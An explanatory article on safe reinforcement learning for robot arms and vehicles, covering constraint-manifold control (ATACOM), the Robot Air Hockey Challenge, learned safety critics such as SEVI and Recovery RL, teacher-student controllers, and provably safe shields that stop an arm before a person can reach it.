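| 0 | 0% |

The policy can push at full strength forever without driving the mallet over the edge. In this one-dimensional example, the mallet also moves away from the edge slowly because the same factor applies in both directions. On a real table, it could still slide along the edge at full speed because that movement does not use up slack.

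In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) give the general formula for any number of joints and limits. With k(s) ≤ 0 for the limits and c = k(s) + μ for the current error in the equations, the controls are

(u, v) = −J⁺ψ − κJ⁺c + Ba

The matrix J describes how the controls change the equations, and J⁺, its pseudo-inverse, finds the smallest controls that produce a desired change. The formula has three parts:

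- −J⁺ψ cancels drift. ψ is the change that would happen without any control, for example because an obstacle is approaching.
- −κJ⁺c corrects errors. It pulls the robot back when the equations no longer hold, and the constant κ sets how strongly.
- Ba carries out the policy's action a. The columns of B are the directions that leave the equations unchanged, so JB = 0.

Putting these controls into the equation for the rate of change of c gives

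ψ + J(u, v) = ψ − ψ − κc + 0 = −κc

The policy's action cancels out, so it cannot push the robot off the surface, and any existing error shrinks exponentially. With κ at 10 per second, an error of 2 millimetres would fall to about 0.7 millimetres in a tenth of a second.

The correction is needed because a digital controller acts in steps. A short straight step along a tangent ends slightly off a curved surface, and these errors add up. The researchers say on Robohub that violations therefore cannot be exactly zero, although faster control can make them as small as desired.

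An arm also has inertia, so a position limit alone would take effect too late. For arms whose controllers set acceleration, Liu and colleagues replace the position limit with one that combines position and speed. On the rail, for example, the new limit could cap the mallet's speed towards the edge at five times the remaining distance per second. The mallet could then approach at up to 50 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the edge, slowing to at most 5 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre.

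The choice of α affects learning and safety. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle 25 times with each of several versions of α, and it never hit the obstacle during training. The gentlest version slowed the robot so much that it could not reach its target in time. Steeper versions interfered less and gave better results, but they need a faster control loop because the safe directions change more abruptly near a limit.

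### The air hockey experiments

Liu and colleagues then trained a seven-joint KUKA arm to hit a puck into a goal under 21 limits. Fourteen kept the joints within their range, five kept the mallet at table height and inside the table's edges, and two kept the elbow and wrist clear of the table. The policy chose joint speeds 50 times a second and earned reward for hitting the puck, hitting it fast and scoring.

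In simulation, with an accurate model of the arm, the robot broke a limit in 0.1 percent of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control frequency and to small errors in following commands.

They also tested what happens when the model is wrong, by giving ATACOM an incorrect maximum joint speed for the arm. When the value was too low, the arm played more slowly but generally broke fewer limits than when it was too high. When it was too high, ATACOM issued commands that the arm could not carry out. The controller reduced them to the true maximum, so the arm no longer followed the safe movement ATACOM had calculated. A low estimate is therefore the safer choice when engineers are unsure of a speed limit.

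A policy trained in simulation scored in 87 percent of simulated attempts but only 12 percent of real ones, because the real puck and arm moved slightly differently. Training from scratch on the real table would have taken more than 100 hours. Liu and colleagues instead trained the existing policy there for another 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot.

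| | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated policy on the real arm | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Conventional planning method | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| After 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

Each evaluation of the learning policy used 100 shots, so the final success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 61 to 80 percent. The conventional planner hit harder but did not adapt to the uneven airflow, which pushed the puck further off course on one side of the table.

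The most interesting result for safe exploration came after 500 episodes, when the policy was worse than at the start but the greatest violation measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The policy's estimates of how good each situation was still reflected the simulator and had to be relearned. The method is designed to limit violations even then, since its protection does not depend on how good the policy is. However, this was one training run on one arm, and the violations were measured in evaluation shots separate from the 3,000 shots in which the robot was learning.

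### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

An open competition gave a broader test, because other teams could choose their own methods. Liu, Günster and colleagues organised it for the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and describe it in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024). Teams developed their players in an ideal simulator, and the organisers evaluated them in another with noise, disturbances, moments when the puck could not be tracked, and a slightly different arm.

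In the qualifying stage, each player attempted three tasks 1,000 times each. It had to score past a moving opponent, stop an incoming puck, and move a puck into a good position for a shot. It collected penalty points in every episode in which it broke a limit:

- 3 points if the mallet left the table area or the correct height.
- 2 points if a joint went outside its permitted range.
- 1 point if a joint moved too fast.
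- Between 0.5 and 2 points if the software took too long to choose an action.

A player with up to 500 penalty points in 1,000 episodes counted as "deployable", one with up to 1,500 as "improvable", and one with more as "non-deployable". These thresholds are generous, since a deployable player could still send its mallet out of bounds in 166 of the episodes or move a joint too fast in half of them. The scoring thus turned hard limits back into a budget for violations, with the same drawback as before. It also penalized serious and slight violations of the same kind equally.

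| Player | Approach | Overall score | Penalty points in its worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Mostly imitation of optimal control | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Reinforcement learning with detailed rewards | 66.2 | 341.0 |
| RL3_polimi | Reinforcement learning and learned rules | 41.0 | 920.0 |
| SpaceR | Reinforcement learning with a learned model | 34.4 | 221.0 |
| ATACOM baseline | Reinforcement learning on the constraint manifold | 27.8 | 33.0 |

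The organisers supplied the ATACOM baseline and write that it was the only player to combine reasonable behaviour with few violations, although its score was well below those of the best teams. Its 33 penalty points came from the defending task. If all were for excessive joint speed, it broke that limit in 33 of 1,000 episodes, or 3.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent in the group's own later simulation. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, but it suggests that the very low violation rate depends on conditions close to those the designers assumed.

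RL3_polimi had the third-highest score but ranked lower because of its violations. It collected only 1.5 penalty points when defending but 920 when shooting. The organisers blame the team's tuning of its rule-based controllers, which coped badly with unfamiliar situations. More generally, they conclude that players trained with penalties for violations may keep to the limits in familiar situations but fail "catastrophically" in others. The penalties teach a player to avoid violations in situations it has practised, but don't prevent them elsewhere.

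The tournament consisted of 15-minute simulated games, and the new thresholds were 45 penalty points for "deployable" and 135 for "improvable". AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its games, scoring 270 goals and conceding eight. Its player relied mainly on model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly uses a model to plan the best movement over the next moments. The player used learning to predict the puck's motion and plan shots. SpaceR came second and Air-HocKIT third.

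The champion never reached the "deployable" level in those games. It collected between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, and still beat opponents with fewer than 45. Judging by the results, a team lost a game over penalty points only if it fell to the "non-deployable" level. Air-HocKIT outscored a team called AJoy 57–2 but lost because a faulty component had given it 238.5 penalty points. AJoy won five games this way while scoring ten goals and conceding 357. After Air-HocKIT repaired the fault, it never exceeded 17 penalty points in a game and lost only to the champion.

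The organisers conclude that players with more built-in knowledge of robotics did better than those that relied on data alone. The results fit that conclusion, but few teams took part and the best ones had previous experience with robots, so we can't tell from the competition how much of their advantage came from their methods and how much from that experience.

### What happened on the real arms

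The organisers also ran the top three players on real arms, outside the competition. All three performed considerably worse than in simulation and needed adjustment by hand, but they could play complete games.

Real hardware adds a delay of about 40 milliseconds between observing the table and carrying out an action. A mallet moving at one metre per second travels 4 centimetres in that time, so a movement that is safe in simulation can end beyond the edge. The players had not trained with this delay. The organisers therefore added another layer of protection that did not depend on any team's method:

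- Software checked every action before the arm carried it out, to keep the mallet from hitting the table's surface or edges, and confirmed that the arm could reach the requested speed and acceleration.
- A conventional controller corrected small errors in the mallet's height.
- A gas spring and a foam core let the mallet give way if the arm pressed too hard.
- If the mallet flipped over, the software lifted it and moved that arm back to its starting position. In other dangerous situations, which were rarer, the game paused until both arms had returned to their starting positions.

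The layer could not correct large errors or fast vertical movements, and mallets did flip during the games. The organisers still consider the layer fundamental to avoiding damage to the arms. A player could therefore finish in the top three of a competition that scored safety and still not be safe on real hardware. The spring and the foam provide some protection even if every calculation is wrong.

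### What ATACOM has to know beforehand

ATACOM replaces trial and error about safety with knowledge that somebody must supply in advance. It needs:

- a formula for every limit that changes smoothly with the robot's state;
- a model of how the robot responds to commands;
- the robot's current state, and the speed of anything else that affects a limit;
- a guarantee that some available action satisfies all the limits at once.

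A factory arm meets most of these conditions. The manufacturer knows the joint limits and the geometry, and *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) points out that several core constraints need only a geometric model. The paper places ATACOM beneath a robot foundation model, a large policy trained on many different tasks, so the limits hold whatever action the policy produces.

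The surroundings are harder to describe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks that learn the distance to a complicated shape, so engineers don't have to write a formula for every object. With this approach, a robot could avoid a person in a shared workspace while holding a cup upright. The protection depends on how accurate the learned distances are.

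Moving obstacles cause further trouble. Liu and colleagues tested a simulated robot among ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns, and counted how often it reached its target without a collision:

| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact speeds known | Speeds estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal to the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
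| One and a half times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with perfect information, ATACOM could not always prevent collisions once the obstacles could move as fast as the robot, because sometimes no action could avoid them all. The method considers only the present moment. On Robohub, the researchers give the example of prey that avoids each predator individually but still ends up surrounded. A robot arm could be trapped similarly between a worker and a wall, so ATACOM would need to be combined with some form of planning in a shared workspace.

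### Learning when the dynamics are uncertain

Some robots are hard to model in advance. A small race car, for example, slides differently on different floors, and if the model is wrong, an action that seemed safe can cause a crash. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) account for such errors by testing each policy on many plausible models instead of one.

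They return to the constrained Markov decision process, but require the robot to respect its budget in every episode of learning, not just at the end. The algorithm starts with a rough model and a known bound on how wrong it could be. From this it draws M possible versions of the robot's dynamics. Before each episode it looks for the policy with the best expected return under its current best estimate of the dynamics, subject to

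C(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f₁ to f_M

C(π, fₘ) is the expected cost of the policy if model fₘ were true. The margin Δ allows for the gap between the real robot and the closest sample. As the robot gathers data, the algorithm adjusts the samples to rule out dynamics that no longer fit the data, so the policy can become less cautious.

The proof works if at least one sampled model is close enough to reality. If each sample has a probability p of being this close, the chance that all M miss is (1 − p)^M. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes 299 samples if p is 1 percent, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1 percent. The number grows quickly as the initial model becomes less certain. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but using fewer provides experimental evidence of safety, not the full guarantee.

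To encourage exploration, other methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states, but the bonus is difficult to tune. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to pass through states where the model is sufficiently uncertain. If the best safe policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. The algorithm stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement any more, at which point there is little left to learn. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the final policy is close to the best that the robot could reach through a series of safe policies.

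In simulated tests, including swinging up a pendulum, the algorithm stayed within its budget throughout, while a version that used only the average model did not. Vignola and colleagues then tried it on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. They first trained it on recordings of real drives, then let it continue learning on the track. Over three runs, it improved on its starting policy while staying within the safety budget, and the version that used only the average incurred higher safety penalties. These runs support the idea, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to them because the car used a group of neural networks instead of the statistical models in the proof.

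This approach needs less knowledge than ATACOM, but someone must still bound the error of the initial model and supply at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because nobody can certify even the first action as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. Their approach also relies on someone returning the robot to its starting position after each episode.

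The weaker requirement also provides weaker safety, because a robot can stay within a limit on expected cost and still cause a rare disaster. For the car, the cost was the energy lost in collisions, and a limit on that can permit a light bump. Vignola and colleagues leave it to future research to enforce limits in every state with similar guarantees for complex robots. Both methods also need a person to express the danger as a formula, which is possible for a joint angle but much harder for a slippery grasp. Other researchers train the robot to estimate such danger from experience.

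## Estimating danger when the safety limits cannot be written down

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation. It learns from recorded failures, so engineers do not have to supply equations like those used to protect the air hockey arm. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used a safety critic while a real robot arm learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard.

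SEVI is a safety filter, a component outside the policy that checks each action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. Its critic predicts the risk of a future violation and how uncertain that prediction is. If either is too high, SEVI discards the action and a separate recovery policy moves the arm somewhere safer.

### How the critic learns risk

The critic learns from recorded steps, each labeled c = 1 for a violation and c = 0 otherwise. On the USB task, a violation means entering a forbidden region of the motherboard or pressing too hard. A person marks the first moment of failure in each recording, and all later steps also count as unsafe.

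Both kinds of violation are easy to define, but it is hard to know in advance which movements will cause one, because that depends on the grip, the cable and the shape of the parts. The critic has to learn to predict violations from camera images, force readings and the arm's position and speed.

For each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(next state, next action)

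Here Q is the critic's own risk estimate for the following step. The target is 1 during a violation and slightly below Q otherwise. Repeated training therefore spreads high risk estimates backwards from a failure to the actions that led to it.

The result is a probability of failure, discounted by γ in the same way as rewards. SEVI sets γ to 0.99, so a violation certain to happen in 10 steps gives a risk of 0.90. On the USB task, SEVI rejects actions with a predicted risk of 0.65 or more. The arm takes 10 actions a second, so with a perfect critic, SEVI would start rejecting actions about four seconds before a certain failure.

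Read literally, this threshold would also allow an action with a 60 percent chance of causing a violation on the next step. It makes more sense as a cutoff that worked in tests than as an acceptable level of risk.

### Risk and uncertainty about the risk

A critic might predict a 30 percent risk because 30 percent of the many similar situations in its training data went wrong. It might also predict 30 percent in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and that prediction deserves much less trust.

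Engineers can measure this uncertainty by training several networks and checking how much they disagree. SEVI instead uses a method from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which gets both the prediction and its uncertainty from a single pass through one network.

The critic first converts the risk to a scale without upper or lower limits, z = ln(y / (1 − y)), on which 50 percent becomes 0 and 30 percent becomes −0.85. It treats z as a noisy measurement whose true mean and variance are unknown. The network then outputs four numbers that describe what those unknowns could be:

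- m is the best estimate of the mean, and converting it back gives the predicted risk.
- ν is the strength of the evidence for m, roughly the number of imaginary measurements behind it.
- α and β describe how noisy the measurements are.

The uncertainty about the mean is

u = β / (ν(α − 1))

More evidence means a larger ν and so a smaller u. Training adds a constant multiple of the penalty |z − m|(2ν + α), which is largest when a prediction is far off and its evidence values are high.

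Suppose the arm holds the connector above the slot in two situations. In state A the cable hangs as it did in most recordings, and in state B it lies in an unfamiliar loop across the board. With made-up outputs and the real USB thresholds, SEVI would decide as follows:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate m | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Predicted risk (threshold 0.65) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Evidence ν | 10 | 1 |
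| Noise values α and β | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Uncertainty u (threshold 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Decision | Carry out the action | Hand over to recovery |

A filter that looked only at risk would let the arm continue in both states.

The uncertainty value has a weak mathematical basis. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) show in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the training objective does not determine all four numbers, because the network can lower its loss by shrinking ν whatever the data look like. They find that the method still works fairly well because ν reflects how quickly the prediction settled during training. They conclude that only relative changes in the uncertainty are meaningful. State B is therefore less familiar than state A, but not necessarily ten times less.

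Shithil and Liu tested whether uncertainty at least falls as training data increases. They recorded 200 failures in which the robot got stuck between the motherboard's VGA ports, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. On 50 new failures from the same place, uncertainty fell with each increase in training data.

### Setting the thresholds and recovering

To set the thresholds, Shithil and Liu collected 50 successful and 50 failed attempts for each task. They tried several pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. The thresholds stayed fixed during learning. Changing both by 20 percent altered the success rate on the USB task by less than 5 percent, but Shithil and Liu do not report how it affected the number of violations.

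The recovery policy is trained to reduce risk, not to finish the task. Shithil and Liu trained it on 200 recordings in which a person steered the arm from near-failure back to safety, for example by pulling the connector away after an unwanted contact. They used only recordings because experimenting near failure could break something. The policy's reward is the negative of the predicted risk, and a second training term keeps its actions close to the person's.

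During recovery, the task policy keeps proposing actions, and it regains control when a proposal passes both thresholds. SEVI does not check the recovery actions. The recovery policy learned from the same critic's risk estimates, so a mistake in those estimates could affect both the decision to start recovery and the actions taken during it.

### Fewer violations, but not none

Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with five alternatives on the USB task and two simulated tasks, which were pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg. SERL and SAC learn without a safety filter, and SAC-C adds a penalty for violations. The SQRL version has a critic that predicts only risk, and the fifth alternative is SEVI without its uncertainty threshold. The last two use the same recovery policy as the full system.

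Each cell gives the final success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe events during one training run:

| Method | Block | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 67%, 270 | 52%, 450 | 71%, 56 |
| SAC | 63%, 298 | 49%, 467 | 61%, 49 |
| SAC-C | 71%, 281 | 55%, 410 | 70%, 37 |
| SQRL version | 75%, 220 | 61%, 358 | 68%, 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 77%, 234 | 63%, 360 | 66%, 32 |
| SEVI | 81%, 154 | 67%, 310 | 83%, 15 |

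On the real arm, each method had three three-hour training runs, each followed by 50 test attempts. SEVI had 57 percent fewer unsafe events than the SQRL version and the highest success rate. The risk-only version did about as well as SQRL, so most of the improvement seems to come from the uncertainty threshold.

Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu state plainly that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations.

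SEVI's critic, which needs a single network pass, took 2.6 milliseconds per action, and a group of five networks took 8.2. The arm had 100 milliseconds between actions, so the group would also have been fast enough here, although its predictions were less accurate.

### Recovery RL and later systems

SEVI's division between a task policy and a recovery policy comes from *Recovery RL*, a 2020 paper from the University of California, Berkeley. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues argued that a single policy struggles to learn both the task and how to stay safe, because learning a task requires exploration and safety restricts it. They therefore trained one policy only for the task and another only to reduce the predicted risk. The second policy took over whenever that risk exceeded a threshold.

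In a test of Recovery RL, a surgical research robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. Before learning began, the critic trained on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained violations. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

Its remaining violations had different causes on different tasks. In a simulated task that involved pulling a block from between others, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95 percent of violations, so the critic had predicted enough risk to trigger recovery, but recovery failed or started too late. On the real robot, recovery was not active in any of the violations because the critic had predicted too little risk to trigger it. SEVI's uncertainty threshold addresses the second problem by triggering recovery even when the predicted risk is low.

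Other systems have kept the same basic structure. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) combines a recovery policy with a critic based on a learned model of the robot's surroundings. It reports 73 percent fewer failures that needed human help, such as spilled water or broken glass, during training on real robots. *Recova* (2026) also develops recovery behaviour in a reconstruction of the scene and tracks how often people have to intervene.

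### A trusted controller that teaches the learner

If engineers can write down the safety limits and model the robot reasonably well, they can use a conventional controller for recovery instead of a learned policy. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) calls this controller the teacher and the learning policy the student.

The student may act freely inside a region smaller than the full safe region. When the robot reaches the inner boundary, the teacher takes over and steers it back. The gap between the two boundaries allows for delays in sensing and movement. For example, if a walking robot's body height can safely vary by 10 centimetres, the teacher might take over once it has varied by 6.

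The teacher updates its physical model from the latest sensor reading and calculates a new control rule each time it takes over. Mao and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot within its limits, provided the model's error stays below a known bound.

Real-DRL's student also learns from the teacher's actions. Real-DRL stores these actions separately and uses more of them for training as the robot approaches its limits. With one possible setting, two of the five examples in a batch come from the teacher when the robot is 40 percent of the way to the boundary on Real-DRL's danger scale, and all five come from the teacher when it reaches the boundary. Recovery RL instead records the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced it, so that the task policy learns what its own proposals lead to.

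Mao and colleagues tested this on a real four-legged robot. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, they switched off the teacher, and the student walked safely without it. In a simulated outdoor course, the teacher alone reached all four waypoints in 55.5 seconds, while the full system took 45.3. With each of four competing methods, the robot fell or hit something.

Real-DRL does not need examples of failure to recognise danger, and its protection comes with a proof. But its safety limits must be written as inequalities on measurable quantities such as height or speed. Such limits work for keeping a robot upright but are of little use for predicting when a bag will spill.

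### Is it worth learning from failures?

A safety critic can only learn about danger after something goes wrong. On the USB task, SEVI avoided about 41 unsafe events per training run compared with SERL, but just setting its thresholds took 50 failed attempts. Counting those, the first run involved at least 65 failures, compared with 56 without a filter. SEVI is therefore worthwhile only if engineers reuse the critic in further runs or if the earlier failures are less harmful than the ones it prevents.

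There is a good case that failures staged for training can be less harmful than those a robot causes while learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that people can supervise staged failures, whereas a learning robot's own accidents are uncontrolled. For example, an engineer could slowly push a connector against the wrong port on a scrap motherboard. This doesn't help with injuries to people, which nobody can stage for training.

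The critic can also be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low. When Shithil and Liu changed the cable layout and added unfamiliar objects around the USB slot, the share of unsafe attempts that SEVI detected fell from 82 to 57 percent. The risk-only version detected 54 percent, so the uncertainty threshold added little in the conditions it was meant for.

Adding the uncertainty trigger coincided with fewer false alarms: SEVI correctly passed 91 percent of safe attempts, compared with 64 percent for the risk-only version. This is puzzling because a second trigger can only add alarms. The two versions may have used different risk thresholds or separately trained critics, in which case the uncertainty trigger doesn't account for all of SEVI's better results.

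The main argument for safety critics is that many hazards cannot be captured in a usable equation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. A person can easily see a spill in a photograph, but describing one in terms of joint angles is almost impossible. If the robot pulls too sharply, the spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag, so a rule that waits for a visible spill acts too late.

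They trained one network to recognise failures in labelled images and another to predict how the scene would change after each action. Their filter uses both networks to learn which situations will end in failure whatever the robot does next, and intervenes before the robot reaches one. It corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the sweets. They note that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the two networks.

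Jamming is a weaker example, because a simple rule can sometimes deal with it. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot arm as stuck if, near the socket, it advances less than 5 millimetres along a demonstrated path in 20 steps. The software then moves the arm back to a preset point and replays that part of the demonstration. With this rule and similar guidance along the rest of the path, the arm inserted a USB plug in 50 out of 50 attempts after eight minutes of training. The rule reacts only after the arm is stuck, which may be acceptable for a sturdy plug, but reacting afterwards can't prevent a torn cable or a spilled drink.

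Engineers can also protect the same arm with both a learned critic and written limits. On the USB task, a conventional controller could cap the contact force whatever the critic predicts, while the critic is meant to prevent the jams that lead to high forces. Shithil and Liu plan to combine SEVI more closely with methods that enforce formal limits.

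## A learning robot arm that must always be able to stop for people

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) of the Technical University of Munich placed a safety filter between a learning policy and a simulated six-joint arm on a workbench that a person also uses. The filter allows a movement only if the arm could still stop completely afterwards before the person could touch it. It calculates this from where the person is, how fast people can move and how quickly the arm can stop. The filter relies on a calculation because nobody can train a safety critic on recordings of a robot arm injuring people. Thumm and Althoff call the filter a shield, a word other researchers use for filters computed from rules written in logic.

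### How far a person gets before the arm stops

Suppose that a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and that the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres

If the person is only 50 centimetres away when the sensors detect the danger, the arm may still be moving when it touches them. A full calculation also adds the arm's braking distance and possible sensor error.

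The filter computes a *reachable set*, which contains every place that any part of the person's body could reach in a given time, rather than predicting where the person will go. Thumm and Althoff assume that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from the machine-safety standard ISO 13855. At that speed, the person in the example could cover 80 centimetres. The software encloses each part of the body and each section of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap.

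Harder braking makes the reachable set smaller. Thumm and Althoff keep normal movements gentle but let an emergency stop use the highest acceleration the manufacturer allows. From the top joint speed of 2 radians per second, a gentle stop would take about 1.1 seconds, long enough for a person to cover 2.3 metres. The emergency stop takes about 0.23 seconds, in which a person could cover 45 centimetres. An arm moving more slowly stops even sooner, so it can work closer to people.

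### Why the filter also protects an untrained policy

The policy picks a new target position for the joints five times a second. A person could move 40 centimetres between two of those decisions, so the filter runs much faster, once every 4 milliseconds. In each cycle:

1. The software plans the next 4 milliseconds of the movement that the policy wants, followed by a complete stop.
2. It compares the space that the arm would sweep with the space that the person could reach before the arm is at rest.
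3. If the two do not overlap, the arm makes the movement and keeps the new stop in reserve.
4. If they overlap, the arm begins the stop that it already had in reserve.

If a later check succeeds while the arm is stopping, the arm speeds up again without finishing the stop, so an intervention may last only a few milliseconds.

The safety proof works by induction. It shows that the arm has a verified stop available at the start, and that if it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next.

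The arm starts at rest, and if it has a verified stop in reserve in one cycle, it will also have one in the next. If the new check succeeds, the arm has a new verified stop. If the check fails, the arm carries out the old one, which is still safe because the earlier check allowed for everywhere the person could go until the arm came to rest.

The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds whether the policy is fully trained, chooses actions at random or aims the arm at the person's head. The filter can therefore protect people from the first minute of training.

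The reserve stop also addresses a weakness of the air hockey method, which considers only the present moment and can leave a robot with no safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that a check may approve an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has at least one approved action of its own. Such a check may reject harmless actions, but it never approves a dangerous one as long as its model of the robot and its surroundings is correct.

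### What the filter changed in simulation

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the filter and one without, each for 6,000 episodes. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. The starting time and position varied between episodes.

In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It hit the person while moving in about 20 percent of episodes without the filter, or roughly 1,200 times, and never with it. Both policies ended with a success rate of about 65 percent, although the one without the filter learned slightly faster.

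In the other experiment, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unprotected policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. Each collision ended the episode, so the policy had little training data from after a successful detour. The protected policy learned to go around the person.

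The scoring may also have encouraged collisions. The arm lost a point for every step until it reached the goal, so it could lose fewer points by colliding quickly than by taking a long detour. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions, but it did not improve the unprotected policy.

Even with the filter on, the simulated person walked into the arm after it had stopped in about 10 percent of the random-goal episodes. Thumm and Althoff call these "safe collisions". A real person would probably walk around a stationary arm, but the simulated person followed a recording and could not react.

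The absence of dangerous collisions is good evidence that the software does what the proof requires. It is weaker evidence that the arm would be safe in a real workshop, because the simulation supplied the person's position and let the arm follow its planned path as the proof assumes.

### Three ways to correct an unsafe action

A filter that rejects an action has to decide what the robot should do instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three approaches:

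- *Replacement* substitutes another action that has passed the check, such as an emergency stop or a random safe action.
- *Projection* finds the safe action closest to the one that the policy wanted.
- *Masking* restricts the policy's choice in advance, so it can only choose safe actions.

In a hypothetical example, an arm can move towards or away from a person at up to 10 centimetres per second. It may currently approach at no more than 4, but it may retreat at any speed. The policy outputs an approach speed of 8.

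| Method | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a stop | Stands still |
| Replacement with a random safe action | Anything from retreating at 10 to approaching at 4 |
| Projection | Approaches at 4 |
| Masking | Approaches at 3.2 |

The masking result comes from Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions. It shrinks the range of actions evenly around its midpoint, here from ±10 to ±4, so a request for 8 becomes 3.2. It also stops the arm from retreating faster than 4, even though a faster retreat would be safe. Masking is much easier when the robot chooses from a short list of actions, because the software can remove the unsafe ones.

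Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times with different random seeds. None of the protected learners broke a safety limit, while the unprotected ones did so even after their performance had levelled off.

On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection was harder to run and needed a backup, because small numerical errors could leave the software unable to find any safe action. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable controller for it. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

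This ranking may not carry over to robot arms near people. Both tasks have simple dynamics and no people moving through the workspace, and the method for computing safe actions becomes too slow for more complex robots. There was little other evidence. A literature search by Krasowski and colleagues returned 620 papers, of which 47 offered hard safety guarantees during learning, and only three of those dealt with robot arms. The Munich arm replaces unsafe actions with an emergency stop, which is often the only option when there's no time to compute every safe action.

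### What interventions do to learning

Suppose the policy selects an approach movement, the filter stops the arm, and nothing bad happens. If the learner records this as the result of approaching, it may learn to favor approaching. If it records the stop instead, it learns from an action that the policy did not select, which some algorithms handle badly.

Krasowski and colleagues tested several ways to record the filter's interventions. It worked best to keep the policy's original action and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. This gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and on average it even beat the unprotected learners. Recording the corrected action helped with projection but made replacement worse, perhaps because a replacement is often very different from anything the policy would have chosen.

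Frequent interventions also distort the learner's experience. A robot that keeps making emergency stops learns much more about stopping than about its task. With projection, a robot spends too much time at the edge of what is safe, where the next step may leave it very few options.

On a real arm, repeated hard braking also wears the hardware, unsettles people nearby and wastes time. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for ways to make this braking less frequent while keeping the filter in place.

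They first tried a fixed penalty for each intervention on a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to the correct button. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect. A penalty of 0.1 made the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance collapsed. A fixed penalty had worked on the drone, so the right penalty seems to depend heavily on the task.

They then compared three other methods:

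- Proactive replacement checks the policy's whole action in advance, followed by a stop, instead of only the next few milliseconds. If the action fails, the software tries random alternatives until one passes. If none does, the robot takes a neutral action, such as standing still.
- Proactive projection makes the same check but shortens the movement to the farthest point that passes. If the robot is already somewhere that an obstacle could reach, the software sends it to the nearest free point.
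- A Lagrangian method treats each intervention as a safety cost and trains the policy to stay within a budget.

In a simulated workspace shared with a person, the filter originally intervened in up to 7.5 percent of steps early in training and 2.5 percent later. Both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25 percent, or one intervention instead of ten in a full episode of 400 steps. Proactive replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it slightly. The Lagrangian method failed to learn a useful policy even after extensive tuning.

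In Safety Gym, by contrast, projection greatly reduced interventions, while replacement often failed to find a random action that passed. Neither method has to succeed every time, because the original filter still checks the movement and can stop the robot.

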